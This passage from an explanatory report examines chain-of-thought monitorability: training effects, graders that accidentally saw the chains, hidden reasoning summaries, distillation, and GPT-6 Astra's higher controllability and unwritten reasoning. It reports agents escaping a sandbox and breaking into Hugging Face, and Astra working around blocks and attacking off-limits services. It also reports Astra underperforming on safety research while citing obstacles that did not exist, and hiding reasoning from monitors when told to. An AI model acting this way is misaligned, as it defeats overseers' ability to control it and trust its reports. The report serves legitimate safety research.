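A monitor with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the first monitor reads 10,000 runs, of which only ten involve cheating. It catches eight of them and also flags 999 honest runs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. So many false alarms would overwhelm human reviewers, but Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the response takes little effort, such as having the model try again.

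Testers running intervention evaluations have to select questions on which the hint affected the answer, because otherwise there is nothing to detect. But chance can make a useless hint appear to work. With 30 responses to each version of a question, the model might happen to choose the hinted option 18 times with the hint and 13 times without it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer uses OpenAI's public evaluations, therefore selects questions with one set of responses and calculates the score from another. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

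### More thinking, more training and bigger models

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. But monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. This fits METR's point about behaviour that requires no reasoning.

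Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", to give the monitor more text. This improved detection, particularly at low reasoning effort. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given only the model's reply to the follow-up, without the chain of thought behind it, which agrees with Young's finding that models leave more out of their answers than out of their chains of thought.

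Larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning models were better monitors at higher reasoning effort. When they monitored o4-mini, extra effort improved detection faster if they could read its chain of thought. Developers hope to use weaker models they trust to watch stronger ones they don't, so a way to improve detection with more computation would be valuable.

Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability at the scale OpenAI was using in 2025. During two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs at one company are limited evidence, and OpenAI acknowledged that much larger runs might have a different effect.

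The size of the base model also matters. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models, the largest using about 100 times as much compute as the smallest, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could come close to a larger one at low effort on capability tests, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of using the smaller model in this way a monitorability tax.

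Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves 70 per cent of problems using 1,000 tokens each and has a monitorability score of 0.5. A small model solves 68 per cent using 8,000 tokens each and has a score of 0.7. If the small model's tokens cost a quarter as much, the user pays twice as much per answer and loses two percentage points of accuracy for a system that is easier to monitor. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the system could do if it misbehaved. The size of this monitorability tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model in the family only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

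By November 2026, OpenAI was more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team that included Pachocki (2026) studied what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can change the way they write one when told to. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. The 2025 study measured how well monitors did during two runs, so this conclusion doesn't directly contradict its result, but it does make it risky to assume that the result still holds at a larger scale. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that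 OpenAI had already measured a decline in GPT-6 Astra.

### Chains graded by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that, against its own rule, the language models that graded attempts could see the chains of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. It discovered this after building software to detect such grading and scanning its past training runs.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, reviewed an early draft of the disclosure. Its account, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes OpenAI's main checks:

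- OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the chain, and found no easily measurable difference.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI trained models with deliberate pressure on the chain to see when its properties would change. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had received.

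Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage. The evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The remaining concern is that the checks could miss a rare but important change.

The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of all attempts. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish to gain power in one in 1,000 of those attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The penalty would then apply to 15 in every million attempts overall. (Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, a multiplication error.) The model might gradually learn not to mention that wish, with no other change in its reasoning.

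Comparing the graders probably wouldn't reveal this. Redwood suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts could disagree 3 per cent of the time even if neither saw the chain of thought, so a much rarer effect would be too small to detect. The monitorability score might not change either, because ordinary cheating would still show in the chain. The experiments measured other properties, such as how confident the chain sounded, which training may affect at a different rate.

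Whether 15 attempts in a million could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret, so nobody outside the company can settle the question. Redwood argues that leading companies use so much reinforcement learning that a tiny fraction of it could exceed the total in almost any published experiment on the subject. The corrected figure weakens this argument. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

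Redwood estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that the accident had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying thoughts. Even if it had, the model's chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But developers would lose an early warning that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its output might inherit the problem.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood, graders could see the chain of thought in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier Redwood article, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, noted that Anthropic relied little on monitorability in its safety case. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains of thought free of training pressure, which suggests that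 it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company does so.

Redwood also warns against focusing only on accidental grading. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits of leaving things out. Rewards for the final output can also change the chain of thought, since the same parameters produce both. Either effect could matter more than the few attempts that OpenAI graded by mistake.

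### Monitors in use

OpenAI now relies on monitoring during both training and use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates monitorability before it releases a model and monitors all internal use that involves tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes layered monitoring by probes that look for patterns in a model's activations, reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can go through a whole transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

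OpenAI tested the system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the new safeguards. In a live incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much reading the chain of thought contributed, because the other layers were running too.

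Reading the chain of thought can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed more violations when it received the full chain of thought and the record of actions than when it received the record alone. The cause is unknown, but a plausible explanation may lead the monitor to accept an action that would have looked suspicious on its own. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so a monitor may accept a bad argument for the same reason the other model wrote it.

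Exame also reports that other researchers have found situations in which the chain revealed problems that monitors had missed when they saw only the actions. A developer could therefore run one monitor on the actions and another on both the actions and the chain, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. A false excuse in the chain might mislead the second monitor, but an alarm from the first would still stand. This arrangement would raise more false alarms, and it would still miss a violation that looks harmless in the actions and has a convincing explanation in the chain.

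## Who gets to see the chain of thought

OpenAI's monitors can read a model's full chain of thought, but its customers can't. OpenAI made this choice when it announced o1 in September 2024. Users saw a summary written by a model, and OpenAI tried to teach o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answers. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the chain had disadvantages, and gave several reasons for doing so:

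- The chain is useful for monitoring only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train it to comply with policies or please users.
- A chain without such training may contain things that OpenAI does not want to show users directly.
- User experience and competitive advantage also played a part.

### Whether the reasons fit together

OpenAI has a reason not to publish a chain of thought that it hasn't trained to be presentable. But it could have shown users the raw text and kept their reactions out of training. The safety argument for hiding the chain therefore depends on the prediction that companies that publish their chains will eventually train them to be presentable.

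DeepSeek published R1's chains of thought and also shaped them in training through its language and safety rewards. But hiding the chain of thought doesn't remove all training pressure on it, since OpenAI's graders saw chains by accident during training.

The promise to leave the chain alone is hard to reconcile with another part of the o1 announcement, where OpenAI wrote that building its rules for the model's behaviour into the chain was an effective way to teach them. On a set of difficult prompts that included jailbreaks, o1-preview responded safely 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for GPT-4o. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI o1* thought the two passages seemed contradictory but could imagine ways to make them consistent. For instance, OpenAI may have taught the rules through worked examples and then ignored the chain when it gave rewards. The examples would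 still have influenced what the model wrote in the chain about those rules.

The competitive reason would justify hiding even a harmless chain of thought. Willison took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training models on its chains, and he called the decision to hide them a big step backwards for developers like him.

### What other developers chose

In its 2025 documentation, DeepSeek told customers that they could "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought. The company could hardly have hidden it, because it had released R1's parameters, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read every token it generates. The same is true of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model family. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full chain, and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now.

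Anthropic at first showed the full chain of thought, then showed less and less of it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview returned no thinking text unless the customer asked for a summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

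Google made a similar change in May 2025, when it replaced the raw chains in AI Studio, its website for developers, with summaries. It had already removed raw chains from its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, developers complained that they could no longer see where the model had gone wrong. One user wrote that flaws in their work had been mentioned openly in the chain but not in the final answer, which is in line with Young's comparison of chains and answers. Another said they now found DeepSeek-R1 more valuable than Gemini.

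VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies Logan Kilpatrick as the Google manager who replied. He called the summaries "purely cosmetic", since the model still reasoned in full, and said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. But he accepted that developers needed the raw thoughts, and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He could also imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models did more on their own.

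The table shows what customers could see in the second half of 2026. It draws on OpenAI's current developer guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Google's page dates from June, but its newer Japanese version, *Gemini の思考*, describes the same arrangement.

| Developer and models | Shown by default | Available on request | Full chain available? |
|---|---|---|---|
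| OpenAI, hosted models | Nothing | Summary, sometimes only after the customer's organisation is verified | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Full chain | | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and newer | Nothing | Summary | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and older Claude 4 models | Summary | | No |
| Google, Gemini | Nothing | Summary | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 in thinking mode | Full chain | | Yes |

Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for every token of the hidden chain of thought, whether or not they see a summary. They can also receive the chain in encrypted form, which they can't read, and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it.

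OpenAI deletes these encrypted chains from a conversation if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also deletes them if the customer edits earlier parts of the conversation. OpenAI calls these deletions one of its "safeguards against distillation" but doesn't explain how they help. One possible reason is that a weaker model might be easier to trick into repeating the reasoning it has received. Customers who switch models for ordinary reasons also lose the reasoning, and the tests on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much that can matter.

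### Training on a rival's reasoning

Published chains are valuable to competitors because they contain the steps that the original developer had to discover through training. In DeepSeek's experiments, a Qwen model did far better at mathematics after training on R1's output than after learning from its own attempts. A competitor may not need many examples, since s1 used only 1,000.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported this as an alleged violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's post refers only to its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

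Most of this activity targeted programming and tool use, but some targeted reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's chains of thought. If Anthropic is right, summaries did not stop rivals from obtaining reasoning to train on.

A reconstructed chain may also be good enough to train a competing model. VentureBeat mentions experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully selected reasoning. If that holds more widely, hiding the real chain protects developers less than they hope, because a competitor can collect answers and have a model invent the steps.

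Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. But the post does not include the underlying records, so readers can't check this. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It alleges that the companies requested text through fraudulent accounts, which is very different from picking up OpenAI's answers from web pages, as DeepSeek had acknowledged doing.

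Anthropic has since made this kind of copying harder. Several of its newer models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the software labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". A customer who only wants to understand a mistake might word a request similarly. Anthropic advises such customers to read the summaries instead.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the reasoning than the one that produced it. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't compare them with the original. Suppose a model writes "Let's hack" in its chain of thought and then produces a program that always returns 119. The summary might be "The model wrote a function and confirmed that it passed the test." That would be accurate but omit the one sentence that showed the model was cheating.

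Full chains aren't easy to use either. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He thinks most users would understand a summary better, but questions how well it would reflect what the model did. He also doubts that the full chain is a reliable guide to how a model solves problems. But a monitoring program can search 30 pages for signs of cheating far more easily than a person can.

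Researchers have the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2025, OpenAI compared how easily its own models and other companies' models could be monitored, using outside models that return their full chains: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model distilled from R1. The paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than these models at the highest reasoning effort. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about ten months old by then, and the Qwen model had only 8 billion parameters, so the result shows little about the best models of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic's current guide does not list Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none of the Claude models it lists returns its full chain.

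Most independent evidence on faithfulness therefore comes from open models and a few older closed ones. For the leading closed models, the public depends largely on developers' tests of their own models. For example, OpenAI found that monitorability declined in GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't repeat that measurement with the summaries OpenAI sells.

### Whether evaluators should have a right to full access

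Outside evaluators can get more access than customers do, but only if the developer agrees. OpenAI let Redwood Research read a draft of its report on accidental grading but did not reveal the size of the training run. Redwood Research has offered to review similar documents from other companies, which can decline. The UK AI Security Institute treats the loss of access as part of a wider problem. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) draws on expert interviews to study how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

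One argument for a legal duty to give evaluators full access is that the public has an interest in whether monitoring works. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring could become increasingly important for public safety and national security as AI systems take on higher-stakes work. If so, someone other than the developer should be able to test whether it works. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed chains to graders by mistake, so a company's stated policy is not enough to show that its chains are free of training pressure.

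Most of OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought don't apply to evaluators. Evaluators can cope with an unpolished chain, and their opinions of it don't have to influence training. Copying is still a risk, since every additional reader could leak the text, but evaluators could reduce that risk by working on the developer's own computers.

A duty could also backfire, because if a suspicious-looking chain can delay a release, developers have an incentive to train models to write more reassuring ones. OpenAI found that such training can teach models to hide their intentions. Evaluators would therefore also need to know whether training had rewarded or penalised the chain. They would need records of the model's actions too, because reading the chain can make a monitor miss more, as it did in the UK institute's simulation.

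The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, favours research and common standards. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could leave developers unable to read a model's reasoning. The brief recommends making monitorability a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. A developer could follow that advice without letting outsiders read a model's chain of thought.

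Redwood Research has proposed a compromise on the related question of how much step-by-step computation a model's design allows it to do without writing anything down. Companies would report this, and outside evaluators would verify the reports by interviewing employees, without having to see the design itself. Employees could also tell the evaluators in confidence if a report was false. The reports would cover both internal prototypes and released models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

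Interviews are a good way to check facts that employees already know, such as how a model is built or whether graders could see its chains. They are less useful for checking a monitorability score, because nobody knows how much a model's chains reveal until someone has tested them. To check the score, evaluators would have to run their own monitors on the full text of the chains.

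## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

Access to the full chain of thought helps an evaluator less if the model can control what it writes there. Controllability is the degree to which a model can change how it writes its chain of thought when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was low in every model it had tested. Six months later, it released a model with much higher controllability that could also solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

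### The reassuring result

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing test, such as GPQA, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words connected with the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. For the baker's problem, the instruction might be to avoid the word "tray". The score is the share of chains that follow the instruction.

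These instructions are harmless. The idea behind the test is that a model that can't keep a word out of its chain of thought probably can't keep a plan out of it either.

According to Shivam in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the 13 models included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their scores ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The models usually understood the instruction, since they often remarked in the chain of thought that they were breaking it but kept doing so. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised the scores, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

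Larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect tapered off with size. Longer thinking and reinforcement learning both reduced control. The score of one small open model, a mathematics version of OLMo 3, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

Length probably has this effect partly because small error rates add up over many sentences, as they do over many moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Reinforcement learning often makes chains longer, which may explain part of the fall in OLMo's score.

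OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and promised to report them for future models as an early warning.

### What changed with Astra

The warning came with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. Because chain length affects the results so much, OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. Astra scored highest on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March scores, which also covered programming and tool use and weren't limited to one range of lengths.

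The models differed in their approach as well as in how often they slipped. In one example, they had to solve a physics problem while alternating between uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether and how to obey, and reasoned in ordinary text. GPT-5.6 Sol switched mostly to symbols, apparently to avoid having to alternate letters. Astra wrote a short derivation in alternating letters from the first word. All three answered correctly.

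In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and then gave the right name. Answering only required recalling one fact, so the model didn't need the chain of thought.

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own controllability test before the release. OpenAI reports that Astra followed the instruction on 93 per cent of the institute's samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with earlier models, control was much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning.

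### Shorter chains that reveal less

Astra also did worse on the monitorability tests that OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced. At most chain lengths, a monitor that read only the chain had a lower g-mean², which combines how well the monitor recognises bad runs and good ones. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty.

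When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the gap disappeared in several tests, but gaps remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test where a patient's opinion influences the model's answer to a health question. In the health test, the opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain looked independent of the opinion. This resembles the one-sided argument for a professor's answer.

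Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers mentioned planted hints more often on some tests. But monitors given everything still did worse with Astra for most lengths.

The UK institute found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than earlier models', with more unclear phrases. It also found that the summaries available to customers were missing for up to 80 per cent of the reasoning in long cybersecurity runs. An outside monitor that depends on summaries would have had little to read in those runs.

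When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide a task from monitors, it succeeded more often than Sol, but it could not hide its reasoning on tasks that required written steps. The necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues therefore still holds for such tasks, though fewer tasks now require written steps.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

*Think Fast* (2026) measures unwritten reasoning in human time, much as METR does for agents. The researchers collect problems from many benchmarks, estimate how long each takes a person, and make the model answer at once. They then fit a curve to find the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of problem it answers correctly half the time.

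Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. Judging a long record of an AI agent's work takes a person between 50 and 270 minutes, but much of that is reading, which a model does very quickly. Partly for this reason, the estimate of GPT-5.5's horizon, 3.0 minutes, had a wide interval of 0.8 to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* therefore also measures difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens o3-mini used on the same problem. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was between 950 and 2,400 tokens, a much narrower range.

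There are two estimates of Astra's time horizon without written reasoning. The UK institute used competition mathematics and found a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the problems from *Think Fast*. These are some of the scores for direct answers.

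| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The look-up task is a longer version of finding the birth year of *Middlemarch*'s author. Astra made up to ten look-ups in a row without writing any of them down. More strikingly, it solved 92 per cent of 413 ARC-AGI-1 tasks with no written reasoning, whereas o3-preview had needed billions of tokens to reach 87.5 per cent on a different set. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of this result. Astra still fails at some problems when it can't write, as its results on Sudoku and KenKen show.

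Astra did so well that its horizon is hard to estimate. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten benchmarks, and the collection had too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the usual curve gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that no longer distinguish easy from hard questions gave about 9 minutes. The researchers think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

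The fitted curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where P is the chance of success (after a correction for guessing), t is the human time, h is the horizon and s is the steepness. With the imaginary benchmarks included, h is 18.7 minutes and s is 0.554. The curve then predicts success on 84 per cent of one-minute problems, 50 per cent of 19-minute problems and 26 per cent of two-hour problems. It falls so slowly that the length at which Astra succeeds 80 per cent of the time is only about a minute and a half. Without the imaginary benchmarks that figure is one minute, so it depends much less on the researchers' assumptions than the 50 per cent horizon does. What Astra can do reliably without writing is therefore far shorter than "half an hour" suggests.

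Still, the change was much faster than the researchers had expected. In June 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that level within three months. Filler tokens can also raise its scores. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points.

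Readers of the *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* post disagreed about what this means for safety. One argued that a few minutes of hidden thought are enough for a person to consider escaping and choose a harmless-looking first step, and that a model can repeat this any number of times. Another replied that up to an hour of hidden thought is too little for long-term planning against good monitors, if companies are competent.

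The way transformers work partly supports the second view. Only text carries over from one forward pass to the next, so a hundred separate half-hour problems don't add up to 50 hours of connected planning unless the model writes intermediate results into the text, where a monitor can look for them. But that text includes the model's actions and working notes as well as its chain of thought, so a monitor has to read those too.

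### Sending the text round the layers again

Latent reasoning is reasoning in a model's internal activations. Every direct answer involves some of it, but a developer can build a model to do more. One such design is recurrent depth, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it chooses a token.

Going through the layers more than once could let a model handle far more swaps in the cups puzzle. Suppose each round of merging swaps in pairs takes four layers. A model with 20 layers can do five rounds, enough for 32 swaps. If it goes through the same layers four times, it can do 20 rounds, enough for more than a million swaps. None of the arrangements in between appears in the text. The design allows this in principle, but a model might not learn the method in training.

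Recurrent depth can also require less computation than a chain of thought. Running the layers four times takes about four times the computation for one token, while a chain of thought may take thousands of tokens. The model's internal values can carry more information, too. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal values for that token may be thousands of numbers. The disadvantage is that nobody can read those numbers as they would read a sentence.

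The evidence that a leading model uses this design is second-hand. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion article, says that Astra "reportedly" uses recurrent depth, and the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* treats this as fact. TNW (2026) mentions reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company had deliberately limited visibility into the model to improve its capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His concern is reasonable even if the reports are right, because competitors who believe that unwritten reasoning explains Astra's success have a reason to copy it.

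### Looking for the cause

In the system card, OpenAI considers two explanations for Astra's increased controllability unlikely. It is fairly confident that no significant rewards or penalties acted directly on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written steps.

OpenAI's comments on architecture concern only the model's control over its chain of thought. But OpenAI's November study linked some changes in architecture to better reasoning without written steps. A design such as recurrent depth could therefore have made Astra's chains shorter and less informative without giving the model more control over what it writes.

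It is also unclear why reinforcement learning reduced controllability in OLMo but increased it in Astra. One possible explanation is that the OLMo model practised only mathematics, while a commercial model also practises following instructions and may learn to apply them to its chain of thought. Training on text from other models, another factor in the November study, may also have contributed. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that pretraining data may now include many descriptions of how companies monitor chains of thought, a possible factor that OpenAI had not discussed in September. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors contributed to Astra's results.

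The cause matters because some causes are easier to reverse than others. A developer can remove model-written text from the training data or choose a different architecture. But if a better base model is enough to reduce the need for written reasoning, the developer can avoid the problem only by giving up some capability. OpenAI forecast in November that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor, which implies that at least part of the decline comes from better base models.

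Later evidence supports this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, although monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. On 2 December, the UK institute published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), based on its pre-release tests of leading models. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

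### Ability is not intent

A model that can hide its reasoning will not necessarily do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. When nobody told it to misbehave, Astra did better than its predecessor.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
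| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office tasks, without rules on asking first | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have practised on them. The improvements are large, and most are in what the model did, regardless of what it wrote in its chain of thought.

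The last row is weaker evidence, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chains reveal less, it will receive fewer flags even if its behaviour is the same. In 9.6 per cent of those runs, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra still received 57 per cent fewer serious flags when runs in which either model mentioned a possible test were excluded, but this check can't exclude runs in which a model recognised the test and didn't write it down.

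The UK institute also found a serious exception in simulations of difficult security challenges. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether it would attack real projects.

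A later discovery shows how a less informative chain can make misbehaviour harder to detect. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra helped with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks with different stated purposes. Astra met about 16 per cent of the hidden criteria when the stated purpose was to improve capabilities, and about 10 per cent when it was to improve safety. In most of the original sessions, the chain contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

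Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50 per cent, which fits that explanation. Developers most need the chain of thought for problems like this one, where the actions alone look like ordinary poor work. A monitor can recognise a deleted database from the actions.

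### What developers can do instead

OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability and published the results, as Korbak and colleagues had recommended. It released Astra anyway, because it regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. It says it will not let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

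OpenAI is investigating whether future training runs can reverse the rise in controllability, and whether training can make chains more informative without encouraging the model to hide things. Choosing what to reward is difficult because rewarding innocent-looking chains would favour cheating that the chain doesn't mention. A safer reward would depend only on whether the chain correctly reveals something the developer already knows, such as a planted hint, so the model would receive the same reward for openly describing cheating as for openly describing honest work.

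The experiments that added CIR and SR to the reward suggest that training can make reasoning chains more informative. But they used a small model, and a developer can reward disclosure only where it knows the truth. It would have been hard to reward Astra for disclosing its underperformance on safety research, because nobody had expected it to underperform.

Another approach is to read the activations directly. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that calculates

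score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at some layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Developers train the probe on examples of good and bad behaviour, then raise an alarm when the score is high. A probe can work on a model that writes nothing, which makes it a natural complement to reading chains. Its weakness is that it learns from known examples and may miss misbehaviour of a new kind. Using its alarms to penalise the model in training could also cause the same trouble as penalising the chain, since the model might learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect.

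OpenAI also mentions confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour, and combinations of several methods. None of these yet provides an account in ordinary words that the model had to write to succeed, as a legible chain does on a hard problem.

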